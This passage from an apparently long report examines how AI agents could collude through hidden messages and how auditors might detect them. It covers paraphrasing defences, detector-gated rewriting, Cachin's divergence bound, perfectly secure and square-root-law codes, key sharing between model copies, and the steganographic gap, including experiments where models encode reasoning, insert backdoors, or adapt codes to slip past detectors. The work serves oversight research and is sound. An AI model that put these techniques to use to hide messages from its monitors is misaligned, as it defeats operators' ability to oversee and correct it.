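These experiments used models from 2023 and codes designed by people. Roger and Greenblatt expected their codes to be stronger than anything a model of the time would invent, because the codes could use hash functions and prior agreement. But they left out codes built to exploit the habits of a particular paraphraser, reasoning that a company would train its paraphraser after it finished training the model. A company that trained its paraphraser earlier would have less protection than they measured.

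### Using a rewrite as a test

An auditor who paraphrases every message may destroy a code without learning that it existed. To find out whether the wording mattered, the auditor has to compare the agents' results with the original messages and with the paraphrases. If the results don't change, the agents didn't need a code in the wording for that task. If they get worse, the paraphrasing may have broken a code or lost something an honest agent needed.

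Researchers have mostly applied this test to the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Here the model is both sender and receiver, because it reads its own earlier text as it writes. Roger and Greenblatt showed that a model can be trained to use a code in this reasoning. They gave GPT-3.5 short biographies from which it could infer a user's politics only by first working out the year of an election. They then trained it to begin with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for a different year. It then agreed with the user's politics 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly. Starting with one of the same sentences at random brought no improvement, so the model was using the information in its choice of sentence.

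In 2025, researchers tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet had learned by itself to hide information in its reasoning. Because training rewards a reasoning model for correct answers, the model might in principle learn to store an intermediate result in its formatting, for example by using a numbered list instead of a bulleted one. The researchers took 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning from an early version of the model and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them in a standard style. They then trained one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases.

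The copy trained on the original reasoning and the copy trained on paraphrases were almost equally accurate on a standard set of maths problems. If the original wording had contained useful hidden steps, training on paraphrases should have lowered accuracy. The reasoning was necessary, because copies that learned to answer with no reasoning, or after counting from 1 to 3,000, did poorly.

This is good evidence that an early version of one model didn't rely on a code in its wording to do maths. It is weaker evidence about other tasks, and no evidence about whether two instances would use a code to keep a secret. The paraphraser could also have left part of a code intact. And a code might have helped the original model learn, even if a copy could later manage without it.

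The researchers informally tried a simpler method, paraphrasing the reasoning while the model was still writing it, but the unfamiliar text seemed to distract the model. That would lower its accuracy even if the reasoning contained no hidden code. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) nevertheless considers requiring a model to perform about as well when a paraphraser rewrites its reasoning after every step. The paper acknowledges that a model without special training may do moderately worse. It also points out that a model could pass by encoding its reasoning in the meaning of the text in an unnatural way, as if a passage about the weather were really about prices.

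The same paper gives a reason to keep the originals. The paraphraser may drop a true statement that the model's reasoning didn't need. An auditor of agents has even more reason to keep both versions, because the counting and known-plaintext tests work only on the sender's exact words.

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines a score called paraphrasability, which measures how much paraphrasing a model's reasoning changes the probability of its answer. The paper tests the score on models that deliberately encode their reasoning with a codebook. Without known examples like these, an auditor who sees no change would not know whether the test can detect a code at all.

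The paraphrases also need checking. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrases with their originals in each of three subjects and judged 98% equivalent in science, 93% in maths and 92% in logic. If the paraphraser alters the argument in 7% of maths problems, a drop of a few percentage points in accuracy is not evidence of a code. Even an otherwise accurate paraphrase can introduce small mistakes. In the Claude experiment, one paraphrase said that the sine of 30 degrees is "about" one half, when it is exactly one half.

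With two agents, the auditor can rewrite a message and watch what the receiver does, which is one form of a replay test.

### Agents that learn to get past the paraphraser

A paraphraser that disrupts the codes agents use now may not disrupt codes they learn while it is in place. Dimgba and Williams describe a 2025 study in which Mathew and colleagues trained language models by trial and error, under both oversight and paraphrasing. Neither measure consistently prevented the models from communicating secretly.

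Training can select for codes that survive paraphrasing. If it rewards two agents for a result that they can get only by sharing a secret, it will strengthen whatever gets the secret across. Paraphrasing breaks codes that depend on the exact wording, so the reward goes to any code that happens to survive, and that code becomes more common. Nobody has to plan this, and the agents don't need to know that the paraphraser exists.

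Agents can also adapt to paraphrasing without any change to their parameters. Dineen and colleagues found that paraphrasing disrupted much of a code that pairs of agents had already developed, but that pairs whose messages were paraphrased from the start still learned to communicate.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) discusses two possible effects of using a paraphraser during training. Paraphrasing could discourage private language, because if a model's reasoning drifts into a form that the paraphraser can't interpret, the rewritten version will lose some of the content and the model's performance will suffer. But the model may instead learn a code that survives paraphrasing.

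One suggested answer is to train with one paraphraser and deploy with another that is as different as possible, in the hope that a code adapted to the first won't survive the second. This should help if the code depends on a quirk of the first paraphraser, such as keeping opening words, but it won't help if the code relies on something every good paraphraser has to preserve.

### Choices that survive any faithful rewrite

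An agent usually chooses what to say as well as how to say it. To limit how much hidden information can survive paraphrasing, Motwani and colleagues treat writing as two steps. Given a prompt x, the model first picks a meaning from a distribution h(x), then picks words to express it. An ideal paraphraser replaces the words and keeps the meaning, so the hidden information that can pass through it is at most H(h(x)), the entropy of the choice of meaning.

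Each of seller A's scripted messages has 4 bits of entropy. An ideal paraphraser removes the 1 bit in the opening letter, which the sellers were using to signal, but leaves the 3 bits in the choice of remark. If A and B instead agreed that a remark about deliveries means "hold" and one about the number of buyers means "lower", paraphrasing would not remove the signal.

The order of a list works the same way. Suppose an agent tells its partner that it will back up the records, update the prices, check the stock, answer the buyers and write a report. If it can do these five tasks in any order, its choice among the 120 orders can carry log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits. That is enough for six separate "hold" or "lower" instructions. A faithful paraphraser will reword each task but keep the order, since the order might matter.

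The paraphraser could remove all 6.9 bits by putting the tasks in alphabetical order, but only if it knew that they were interchangeable. If the agent has to back up the records before it updates the prices, for example, there are still 60 possible orders, or 5.9 bits. A paraphraser that sorted the list without knowing about this restriction might tell the partner to do something harmful. Motwani and colleagues mention a harder case, in which the right order depends on outside events that the monitor can't see. The monitor then can't tell whether the agent chose the order because the work required it or to send a message.

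Motwani and colleagues don't expect agents to reach the theorem's upper bound in practice, partly because language is ambiguous. "She has wings" could describe a bird or be a metaphor, so the receiver can't always work out which meaning the sender picked.

A model can also hide a code in the pattern of its reasoning steps. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that such codes survived paraphrasing better than codes in keywords, although a paraphraser designed to counter them blocked much of the hidden communication.

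Since a paraphraser can't safely remove these choices, the operator may do better to limit them beforehand. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising a model when it gives an unusual example where a standard one would do, or when it makes up a prime number instead of taking one from a common cryptographic library. Trading agents could fill in a form with fixed fields in a fixed order. The auditor can also add choices of content to the features it counts, or compare them with known secrets. A known-plaintext test will detect a seller that mentions deliveries only when it wants to hold its price, even if its messages are paraphrased.

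### What rewriting does to teamwork

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested paraphrasing in ChatDev, a system in which several agents act as the staff of a software company and write programs together. The agents made ten attempts at each of five small programs, including a maze generator, a drawing program and a poker game.

| Result in 50 attempts | No paraphrasing | Paraphraser sees only the message | Paraphraser also sees the context |
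|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Partial success | 19 | 16 | 14 |
| Failure | 16 | 30 | 33 |

A drop from 15 full successes to 4 would happen by chance in only about one in a hundred such experiments. Much of the drop came from the drawing program, which had seven full successes without paraphrasing, none with one paraphraser and one with the other. The poker game never fully succeeded, but it went from seven partial successes without paraphrasing to ten failures with each paraphraser. Hidden channels also persisted, so paraphrasing would have given the operator incomplete protection while greatly reducing the number of successes.

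Paraphrasing is probably difficult to use on messages about software. If one agent writes that a file is called "board_state" and the paraphraser changes this to "the state of the board", the next agent may look for a file that doesn't exist. Exempting names, numbers and code from paraphrasing could prevent such errors, but the sender could then hide its message in the exempt parts. Paraphrasing can also change the meaning of ordinary prose. In the experiment by Dineen and colleagues, one rewrite changed a statement that logs were available into a statement that they were under active review.

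Paraphrasing also takes time. In October 2023, Roger and Greenblatt estimated that using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase GPT-4 would add only 5% to the price but 50% to the waiting time, because the second model has to rewrite the whole answer. In a long exchange between agents, this delay applies to every message.

### Rewriting only the suspicious messages

An operator who can't paraphrase every message might use a detector to choose which ones to paraphrase. StegoGuard-LM (Dimgba and Williams, November 2026) tested how much protection this gives. Two small open models wrote 160 answers to conversational and technical questions, and the researchers produced up to three coded versions of each answer.

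One code hid a bit in nearly every word or word fragment by using a secret key to choose among the eight most likely candidates. Another replaced words with synonyms from a shared codebook and carried only one to four bits. The third added eight bits in invisible characters, leaving the visible text unchanged. The main comparison used the 104 answers on which all three codes worked.

Dimgba and Williams used a small model, Gemma, to rewrite answers whose wording looked suspicious, and a simple program to strip out invisible characters. They counted a hidden message as stopped if the decoder could no longer recover all of it. They compared rewriting every answer with rewriting only those flagged by a detector, which they tested at two settings and which relied mainly on how predictable each answer was.

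| Out of 104 | Rewrite everything | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-choice messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Invisible-character messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean answers altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The paraphrasing method was the same in every column. It stopped 103 of the 104 synonym messages when it ran on all of them, but just one when it ran only on messages the strict detector flagged. The detector missed the rest, so they were never paraphrased, and a better paraphraser would not have stopped them.

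The sensitive detector was more useful. It caused the paraphraser to rewrite about a third of the clean answers but stopped 69% of the synonym messages, roughly twice as many as rewriting a random third of answers would have stopped. If hidden messages are rare, nearly all of the rewritten answers will be clean, so whether the detector is worth using depends on how much rewriting harms them.

The harm is also easy to underestimate. In a smaller test with 48 clean answers, the similarity score between the original and delivered versions averaged about 0.99, where 1 means identical. But 32 of the answers had not changed. The 16 rewritten ones averaged 0.96, and the lowest scored 0.92. Such a score can't show whether a fact has changed, and the same model did both the rewriting and the scoring.

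Dimgba and Williams also let the paraphraser choose its words at random to make it less predictable, but this had no clear benefit. When it rewrote each synonym message three times this way, 10 of the 312 rewrites left the hidden message intact, compared with one of 104 when it always picked the most likely words.

A sender can exploit a detector's weak spot. In the test with 48 answers, the sender had four rounds and could see whether its message got through. Half of the attempts started with the word-choice code and half with synonyms. A sender that kept its first code delivered a total of 10 bits per round, while one that switched codes after each failure delivered 19. Word-choice messages never got through, so all of the delivered bits were in synonyms.

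The gain came from only six of the 48 answers and was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The sender was also limited to a fixed list of codes that it couldn't improve, though it only needed to notice which ones worked. An operator who rewrites selectively should therefore measure how many messages get through for each of the three kinds of code, since an average would hide the success rate of the kind a sender would end up using.

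## When is a hidden message impossible to detect?

A sender can, in principle, hide a message so well that no statistical test of the text will find it. Two AI agents could do this if the sender's messages had exactly the same statistical distribution as its normal writing and the pair shared a key that the auditor didn't have. If the match is inexact, the messages contain some trace, and the auditor needs to know how many messages it takes to detect it.

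### A limit on every detector

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the auditor's task as a choice between the two hypotheses of the likelihood-ratio test. Either a message comes from the cover distribution P_C, or it comes from the distribution of coded messages, P_S. Cachin measured the security of a code by the KL divergence between the two:

D = Σ P_C ln(P_C / P_S)

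The divergence is in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A code is more secure when the divergence is smaller, and perfectly secure when it is zero.

This number limits every possible detector, including those that nobody has invented yet. However complicated a detector is, it ends by either raising an alarm or not. Suppose it raises an alarm for a share α of innocent messages and misses a share β of coded ones. Processing a message can't add evidence about where it came from, so the divergence between the two alarm rates can't be larger than the divergence between the messages themselves:

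α ln[α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α) / β] ≤ D

If a code has a divergence of 0.01 nats per message, a detector that tests messages one at a time with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 3.1% of the coded messages. More training data or a larger neural network won't raise that limit.

The auditor can do better by pooling messages. If the messages are independent, their divergences add up, so n messages provide nD nats. At a fixed false-positive rate, the share of colluding pairs that the best detector misses eventually falls roughly as e^(−nD). To reduce it to 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs about

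n = ln(1,000) / 0.01 ≈ 690 messages.

A seller that posts once an hour would take 69 ten-hour markets to write that many. The estimate is slightly optimistic for the auditor, because it doesn't account for keeping false alarms rare. For a false-positive rate of 1%, Cachin's inequality gives a minimum of 678 messages, but if each message adds only a little evidence, the best test would need about 1,470. All of these figures double if the sender halves the divergence.

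The sellers' S and L code, used in one hour out of ten, has a divergence of about 0.017 nats per message by Cachin's measure, which is in the same range. An auditor who doesn't suspect that particular code will need more messages than the formula gives, because the best test requires knowing both distributions.

### Perfect security

When the divergence is zero, the inequality implies that the detector flags coded and innocent messages at exactly the same rate. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of innocent messages will catch only 1% of coded ones, which is no better than flagging messages at random. A longer transcript doesn't help, because the divergence summed over all its messages is still zero.

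The match has to hold for the whole transcript, including the way each choice depends on earlier ones, and not just for each message.

The simplest perfect code needs a cover in which every option is equally likely, because enciphered text also looks like a string of fair coin tosses. In ordinary language, some options are much likelier than others. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, proved that such uneven covers can also carry perfectly hidden messages at a steady rate, at least when successive pieces of the cover are independent. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) extended this to sources with a limited memory, and showed that the payload can approach the entropy of the cover. No perfect code can exceed that limit, because the receiver can't learn more from a text than the text contains. In the earlier example, a seller's choice among "slow", "quiet",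 "thin" and "patchy" has an entropy of 1.53 bits, so 20 such choices can carry at most about 31 bits.

Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, removed the restrictions on the cover and determined how much a perfect code can send. They used a coupling, which links two random variables without changing the probabilities of either. For example, someone could toss two fair coins separately, or glue them together so that they always land the same way up. An onlooker who sees only one coin sees a fair coin in both cases, but if the coins are glued, an onlooker who knows this can also tell how the other one landed.

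In a hidden channel, the enciphered payload X takes the place of one coin and the text S takes the place of the other. The paper's first theorem is that a hiding method is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling of the two. The second concerns throughput, the amount of information that the text conveys about the payload:

I(X; S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S)

The payload's entropy H(X) is fixed, and perfect security fixes the text's entropy H(S) because the text must look normal. The sender can therefore increase throughput only by reducing the joint entropy H(X, S), which is the uncertainty about the payload and text together. For example, two coins flipped separately have a joint entropy of 2 bits, and seeing one gives no information about the other. If the coins are glued together, their joint entropy falls to 1 bit, and seeing one gives 1 bit of information about the other.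 A perfectly secure method sends as much as possible if and only if its coupling (the joint distribution of payload and text) has the lowest joint entropy available. Computing that minimum exactly is generally too slow, but known approximations come within one bit of it.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested the idea by hiding random 80-bit strings in text from GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019), in synthetic speech and in small images. The divergence they measured was no larger than the computer's rounding error. Most of the older methods they tried had divergences many orders of magnitude larger. They write that a 30-second synthetic voicemail can hide 225 kilobytes, but they presumably meant kilobits, because the entropy they report for speech allows only about 31 kilobytes. 225 kilobits is about 28 kilobytes, enough for several thousand words.

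*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, a paper from April 2026, accepts that the method of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues is perfectly secure but criticises its occasional decoding errors and heavy computation. The method's theorems assume that the sender knows the cover distribution exactly and that the text reaches the receiver unchanged. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that statistical steganalysis may have little value under those assumptions.

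### An auditor with limited time

Perfect security holds against an auditor with unlimited computing power, which no auditor has. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) sets a weaker requirement, under which coded and normal messages may differ as long as nobody can find the difference in a feasible amount of time.

One definition of an undetectable message uses a game. A warden chooses some secret messages and gives them to a sender. The sender either hides them in its texts or ignores them and writes normally, and the warden has to work out which. The code is secure if no efficient warden is noticeably more likely to raise an alarm when the texts contain hidden messages than when they don't.

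The warden in this game knows the hiding method, the history of the conversation and the probability of every normal message. He also chooses the payload, and lacks only the key. This is Kerckhoffs's assumption applied to steganography, and it is a harder test than most auditors of AI agents could set.

The game also covers the order of messages. In the 2009 journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford give the example of a computer that numbers the packets of data it sends. Each packet's number should be one higher than the last, so a warden would soon suspect a computer that sent only odd numbers, even though no single packet would look wrong.

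Hopper and colleagues proved that hidden communication of this kind is possible under two conditions. The sender must be able to draw samples of normal messages, which anyone who can write normally can do. One-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, must also exist. Multiplying two large primes is thought to be one, because recovering the primes from their product is so much harder. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. They also argued that both conditions are necessary. *Provable Secure Universal Steganography of Optimal Rate* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2016) disputed this for one-way functions, though that doesn't help the auditor.

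The cover must also leave the sender some choice. An agent that fills in a form with only one correct answer has no room for a payload, however good its cryptography.

In practice, the two kinds of security differ mainly in the length of the key. A perfectly secure code uses at least one new key bit for every bit of payload, so a pair exchanging a 10,000-bit file must share at least 10,000 random bits and never reuse them. *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (2009) notes that, against an auditor with limited time, the pair can instead stretch a short shared seed with a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random to anyone without the seed. A 128-bit key is then enough for a very long conversation.

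An auditor with unlimited time could try every seed and look for one that turns the transcript into a sensible payload, much as Shannon's imaginary codebreaker tries every key. But no computer could try all 2¹²⁸ seeds, so the evidence may be in the transcript even though no computer could extract it.

### The square-root law

These proofs assume that the sender knows the probability of every possible normal message. Nobody can work out those probabilities for photographs, so a person who hides data in them has to rely on an approximate model of what normal photographs look like. Each coded message then adds a little to the evidence that something is hidden.

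*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) describes a square-root law for imperfect stegosystems. The payload a sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the amount of cover text, so a hundred times the text allows ten times the payload.

The sellers' code shows why. Honest sellers open 20% of their messages with S or L. Every coded message opens with one of those letters, so each one adds 0.8 to the expected number of such openings. The pair uses the code in a few randomly chosen messages, and A writes the rest naturally. The last column shows how often the auditor would catch the pair by counting S and L openings at a 1% false-positive rate.

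| Messages in total | Coded messages | Expected extra openings | Normal variation (one standard deviation) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 13 | 4.5% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 80 | 126 | 4.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 126 | Nearly 100% |

With a hundred times as many messages, the count varies ten times as much by chance, which can hide ten times as many coded messages. If the pair kept using the code in 1% of its messages, there would be a hundred times as many extra openings, and they would soon stand out.

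The divergence gives the same result. If a small share s of the messages is coded, the divergence in this example is about 2s² nats per message, so cutting the share tenfold reduces the evidence in each message about a hundredfold. With m coded messages among n, the total divergence is about 2m²/n nats, which stays constant when m grows in proportion to the square root of n.

Ker proves the square root law for a very simple cover made of n independent random bits. If the payload grows faster than √n, an almost infallible detector exists once n is large enough. If it grows more slowly, every detector eventually becomes almost useless. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves the law for covers in which each element depends on the previous one. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports experiments with four detection methods, and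 the results closely followed the law.

With an imperfect code, any fixed rate of hidden bits per word therefore leads to detection eventually. Ghanem's proposal for auditing tool-using agents predicts a covert bitrate below which an outside detector does no better than chance. For an imperfect code, that bitrate must fall as the transcript gets longer. The law doesn't give the safe number of bits, which depends on how good the sender's cover model is.

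The colluders also need to share a key that tells the receiver which messages to read. Specifying which 100 messages out of 100,000 are coded takes about 1,136 bits. If each coded message carries one bit, the key is more than ten times as long as the payload. The colluders could use a shorter key by choosing from a short list of patterns, but an auditor could then test each pattern. According to Ker, the key must grow at least in proportion to the payload for the square-root law to protect the sender. Against an auditor who can't try every seed, however, a short seed expanded by a pseudorandom generator would be enough.

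### Why a language model may escape the law

In 2009, *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* judged it unlikely that anyone would ever build a perfectly secure system for complex covers such as digital media, because neither side knows the cover source perfectly. That was reasonable when covers came from cameras and microphones, but the software that runs a language model can read off the exact distribution of the model's normal writing.

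Ker separates artificial covers, which are mathematical objects, from empirical covers, which record something in the world. Mathematicians once used artificial covers mainly to make proofs tractable, but AI agents now routinely exchange them as ordinary business messages.

A sender that knows its cover distribution can match it, and its safe payload then grows in proportion to the length of the text. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advised taking the square-root law "with a pinch of salt" because other models of steganography allow this faster growth. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) attributes the difference to the sender's ability to write its own cover.

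The square-root law still applies to an agent that has to guess its own token probabilities, because its guesses will lead to small, systematic errors in what it writes. An agent that writes in the usual way has to guess because it doesn't see these probabilities. The models that Motwani and colleagues tested in 2024 had only limited success with perfectly secure methods, which require a model to simulate them.

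The sender also has to match the right distribution, because an auditor who runs the agents will compare each message with what that agent would normally write given the same prompt and software settings. If the sender used another model's probabilities, its text would look like that model's. Even the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's word choices are, has to be the same. A perfect match in wording still won't help if the agent's secret purpose changes what it writes about.

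However, a sender doesn't need to be perfect to avoid detection in practice. At a divergence of 0.0001 nats per message, a detector would need 69,000 messages instead of the 690 in the earlier calculation. Many pairs of agents will finish their work long before exchanging that many.

### When the agents choose the code

An auditor who doesn't know the code has to search for it, but searching many codes requires only modestly more evidence than testing one. Searching a million codes requires about ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 extra nats of evidence, or about 1,380 more messages if each provides 0.01 nats.

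The main difficulty is listing the codes to check for, because a model can invent codes that nobody has thought of. Hopper and colleagues point out that the exact detection of usable covert channels in a computer system is undecidable, meaning that no program could give the right answer for every system. An auditor can still find particular channels, but no audit tool can be guaranteed to find all of them.

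Hiding messages is also hard for the agents, because the receiver must use the same code as the sender. Motwani and colleagues list what two agents must share for each kind of hiding. To hide a message by making small changes to an existing text, they must agree on which features carry the message and how to encode and decode it. To hide it from an auditor with limited computing power, they also need the same sampling temperature and either public keys or a shared pseudorandom generator. For perfect security, they need a shared list of random digits that they use only once.

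Copies of one model may agree on many of these things without discussing them. But a code that comes entirely from their shared parameters has no key, so under Kerckhoffs's assumption it gives no protection against an auditor with a third copy.

Agents can't establish a secret key by each thinking of the same password, because whatever makes a password easier for them to agree on also makes it easier for an auditor to guess. Suppose that copies of a model try to pick matching passwords, and each copy chooses the same favourite 30% of the time and otherwise something unique. Two agents will then match only 9% of the time, while an auditor who asks a third copy ten times has a 97% chance of getting the favourite at least once.

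This argument is strong against a convention that two copies work out separately, but it depends on the auditor thinking to ask the copy, asking in the right circumstances and getting an honest answer. A model that would collude with another instance might not help the auditor. An outside auditor may also have no copy of the model, or only one from before an update.

Public-key cryptography can remove the need for the agents to share a secret in advance. Anyone can encrypt a message with the receiver's public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. In *Public-Key Steganography*, von Ahn and Hopper proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, two parties who have never met or shared a secret can still hide messages from an auditor with limited computing power. Under one such assumption, they can even establish a shared key within innocent-looking messages.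 Hiding messages without a shared secret is impossible if the auditor has unlimited computing power.

An auditor with a third copy of the model may still be unable to read everything. Each agent could generate random numbers that no other copy has and use them to create a secret. The agents would still need to choose the same method and details, and a mistake in any one could make the message unreadable. If they had to agree on five details, and independently had an 80% chance of agreeing on each, they would agree on all five only about a third of the time.

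Recent evidence suggests that AI agents now find it harder to agree on a hidden channel than to build one. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reports that tool-using agents could already build channels that a monitor reading only their messages would not detect, but that independent agents seldom agreed on every detail of a scheme, key and settings at the first attempt.

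A pair that works together for longer may not need to agree in advance. In one experiment by Dineen and colleagues, receivers learned through repeated interaction to identify a secret from ordinary-looking messages 98.8% of the time. A receiver without the shared history was right about 25% of the time, which is the rate expected from guessing.

The shared history works somewhat like a key, since the messages mean little to an agent that lacks it. But if the auditor has kept complete logs, it is a weaker key than a list of random digits, because the auditor can give the history to a fresh copy of the receiver and see whether the copy can read the messages. An auditor who looks at each message separately or deletes old logs loses this advantage.

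The codes hardest to detect will probably come from pairs of agents that share a random secret. Operators control most of the places where agents could keep such a secret, and can clear or inspect those places more easily than list every possible code.

### Undetectable from the text alone

Every guarantee in this section applies only to the text. A perfectly secure code does not change the distribution of the messages, but the agents still have to store a key, do calculations and use the payload.

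The University of Oxford's announcement of the minimum-entropy-coupling work, Oxford Sparks' *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications*, made this point about human users when it warned that someone might simply find the steganography software on a person's phone. With AI agents, an auditor may find the key in a memory file, the encoding program among the tool calls, or the plan in an agent's written reasoning. The monitor in the study of tool-using agents saw none of these, so its failure shows little about what an auditor with access to them would find.

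The extra calculations also take time. In tests by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, the most efficient setting took roughly ten times as long as running GPT-2, while the fastest took about a tenth as long. The delay would be a smaller share of the total with a modern model, which takes much longer to run, and a sender could hide it by making every reply slow. But unexplained computing time would still give an operator a reason to investigate.

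An operator can also log the probabilities that the model assigned to each word as it wrote. Suppose an honest seller's model is evenly split between "start" and "begin". If a model itself uses that choice to send a known bit, it must strongly favour one of the two words each time. Its finished messages may contain equal numbers of both, as an honest model's would, but the log will show probabilities near 100% and 0% where an honest model would have been undecided. The operator still needs a good baseline, because honest models are sometimes certain too.

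That check would miss the tampered assistant in the experiment by Pandey and colleagues, where the model wrote normally and other software chose among its outputs. Here, the operator could record the random numbers meant for picking each word, rerun the model with them and see whether it produces the message the agent sent. The records would have to be kept out of the attacker's reach, and the operator would have to allow for small differences between computers that sometimes change a word.

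Cachin's model assumes a warden who only reads messages, so an auditor who can also alter them has a further advantage. In the Second World War, postal censors sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random in case they contained a code. Paraphrasing disrupts such codes more thoroughly, and perfect security does not protect a message hidden in the original wording from it. However, Hopper and colleagues proved that hidden messages can survive a warden who may make only limited changes. A paraphraser that must preserve the meaning is such a warden, so an agent can still hide a message in its choice of what to say.

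If a payload changes what the receiver does, an auditor may also be able to detect the channel from that change, without finding anything unusual in the text.

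## Can the receiver's behaviour expose a code that the text does not?

Seller A gains nothing from a hidden instruction unless seller B acts on it. When A writes "Little trading so far", B lowers its price because of the L, while a seller without the code would not change its price in response. An auditor who finds nothing odd in A's messages can therefore compare B's behaviour with that of a similar agent that doesn't have the code.

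The comparison is necessary because honest messages change behaviour too. If A writes that the biggest buyer has left the market, any sensible seller might cut its price. B's response would be suspicious only if B got more information from A's messages than another competent reader could.

### Information that a reader can use

Anwar and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called the steganographic gap. The auditor chooses a question with a known answer and asks each of two agents to answer it both with and without the message. One agent is the receiver. The other, called the Sentinel, is a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code.

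The gap compares how much usable information the message gives each agent. Mutual information takes no account of who is reading, but an enciphered message is useless to someone without the key, and a message in French is useless to someone who reads only English. Usable information is the improvement in a particular reader's score:

I(Z → Y) = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

Here Z is the message, Y is the correct answer, X is whatever the reader has apart from the message, and U is the best average score that this kind of reader can achieve. The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the Sentinel's:

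Δ = I(receiver) − I(Sentinel)

Suppose the auditor asks whether A wants B to hold its price or lower it, and both are equally likely. Without A's message, each agent is right 50% of the time. With the message, the receiver is right 97% of the time and the Sentinel 55% (invented figures). The message raises the receiver's accuracy by 47 percentage points and the Sentinel's by 5, so the gap is 42 points. Dividing by the receiver's 47 gives a normalised gap of 0.89, meaning that the Sentinel missed 89% of the receiver's gain in accuracy.

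The size of the gap depends on how useful the hidden content is for answering the auditor's question, so a single bit that answers it produces a large gap, while a long payload about something else produces none. For text detectors, by contrast, short payloads are generally the hardest to find.

### Coins, ciphers and backdoors

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models that communicate with themselves by writing out reasoning and then using it to answer a question. They had to create the hidden reasoning artificially because these models had little ability to produce it unaided.

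In one experiment, the receiver saw its own reasoning in plain English, while the Sentinel saw a version in which some words had every letter shifted by 13 places. With an equally capable Sentinel, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were enciphered to 1 when all of them were. This checks that the measure responds as expected, but it isn't evidence that the measure can find a real code, because the researchers gave the two agents different texts.

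Another experiment was closer to real collusion. The researchers trained models to keep track of a coin through a series of flips without using the words "heads" and "tails". One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. A second model could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. Reading its own reasoning improved the second model's accuracy by 52 points, but a Sentinel trained without any code words gained almost nothing from reading the same reasoning, for a normalised gap of 0.92. When the Sentinel was the first model, which already knew "Sun" and "Moon", the gap was only 0.29.

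In a third experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to write its reasoning in a cipher while solving programming problems and inserting a backdoor, a hidden flaw triggered by a secret input. The auditor had to identify that input. The gap grew steadily as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. It was smaller for Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may be able to partly decode each other's ciphers, although stricter safety training in GPT-5 could also explain the difference.

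### The wrong question or the wrong Sentinel

The size of the gap for the same text can depend on the question. Shifting letters by 13 places leaves digits unchanged, so a Sentinel reading enciphered reasoning about a maths problem could still use the numbers to find the answer, and the gap was close to zero. The researchers had also inserted remarks showing awareness of being tested into some of the texts. When they asked whether a text contained such a remark, the gap rose sharply as they enciphered more words.

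An auditor therefore has to guess what the agents might be hiding. Anwar and colleagues recommend asking a range of questions based on known threats. This resembles choosing which secrets to include in a known-plaintext test, but the auditor doesn't need to guess which feature of the text carries the code.

The choice of Sentinel matters just as much. A weak Sentinel may miss plain content in an honest message, and the resulting gap would look like evidence of a code. It can also make the gap negative, as happened when a much smaller model read mostly plain reasoning and gained more than the receiver because it had started out worse at the problems. A Sentinel that thinks for longer may break the code. In the coin experiment, the gap shrank as the Sentinel spent more time on each text, because it more often worked out what "Sun" and "Moon" meant. A gap that persists with several capable Sentinels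 is better evidence of a code than a gap with only one.

A code that everyone can read produces no gap between the receiver's performance and the Sentinel's. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide them from the summaries. In the training data, the correct decision depended only on whether the applicant was English or Welsh. The model learned to write gloomy summaries for English applicants and cheerful ones for Welsh applicants, without mentioning nationality. An untrained Sentinel predicted the decisions from the summaries as accurately as the trained model, at 88%.

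By this definition, the summaries were not steganographic, even though the model was passing on forbidden information. There would also be no gap if copies of a model used a convention stored in their shared parameters and the Sentinel were another copy. An auditor who suspects such a convention should therefore use a Sentinel from another model family.

### Replaying a message with new wording

Denamganaï's test measures whether the exact wording of a message affects what the receiver does in its own task, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a question. If B is following a code in A's opening letters, rewording A's message should change B's price but not an outsider's, since an outsider has no reason to respond to those letters.

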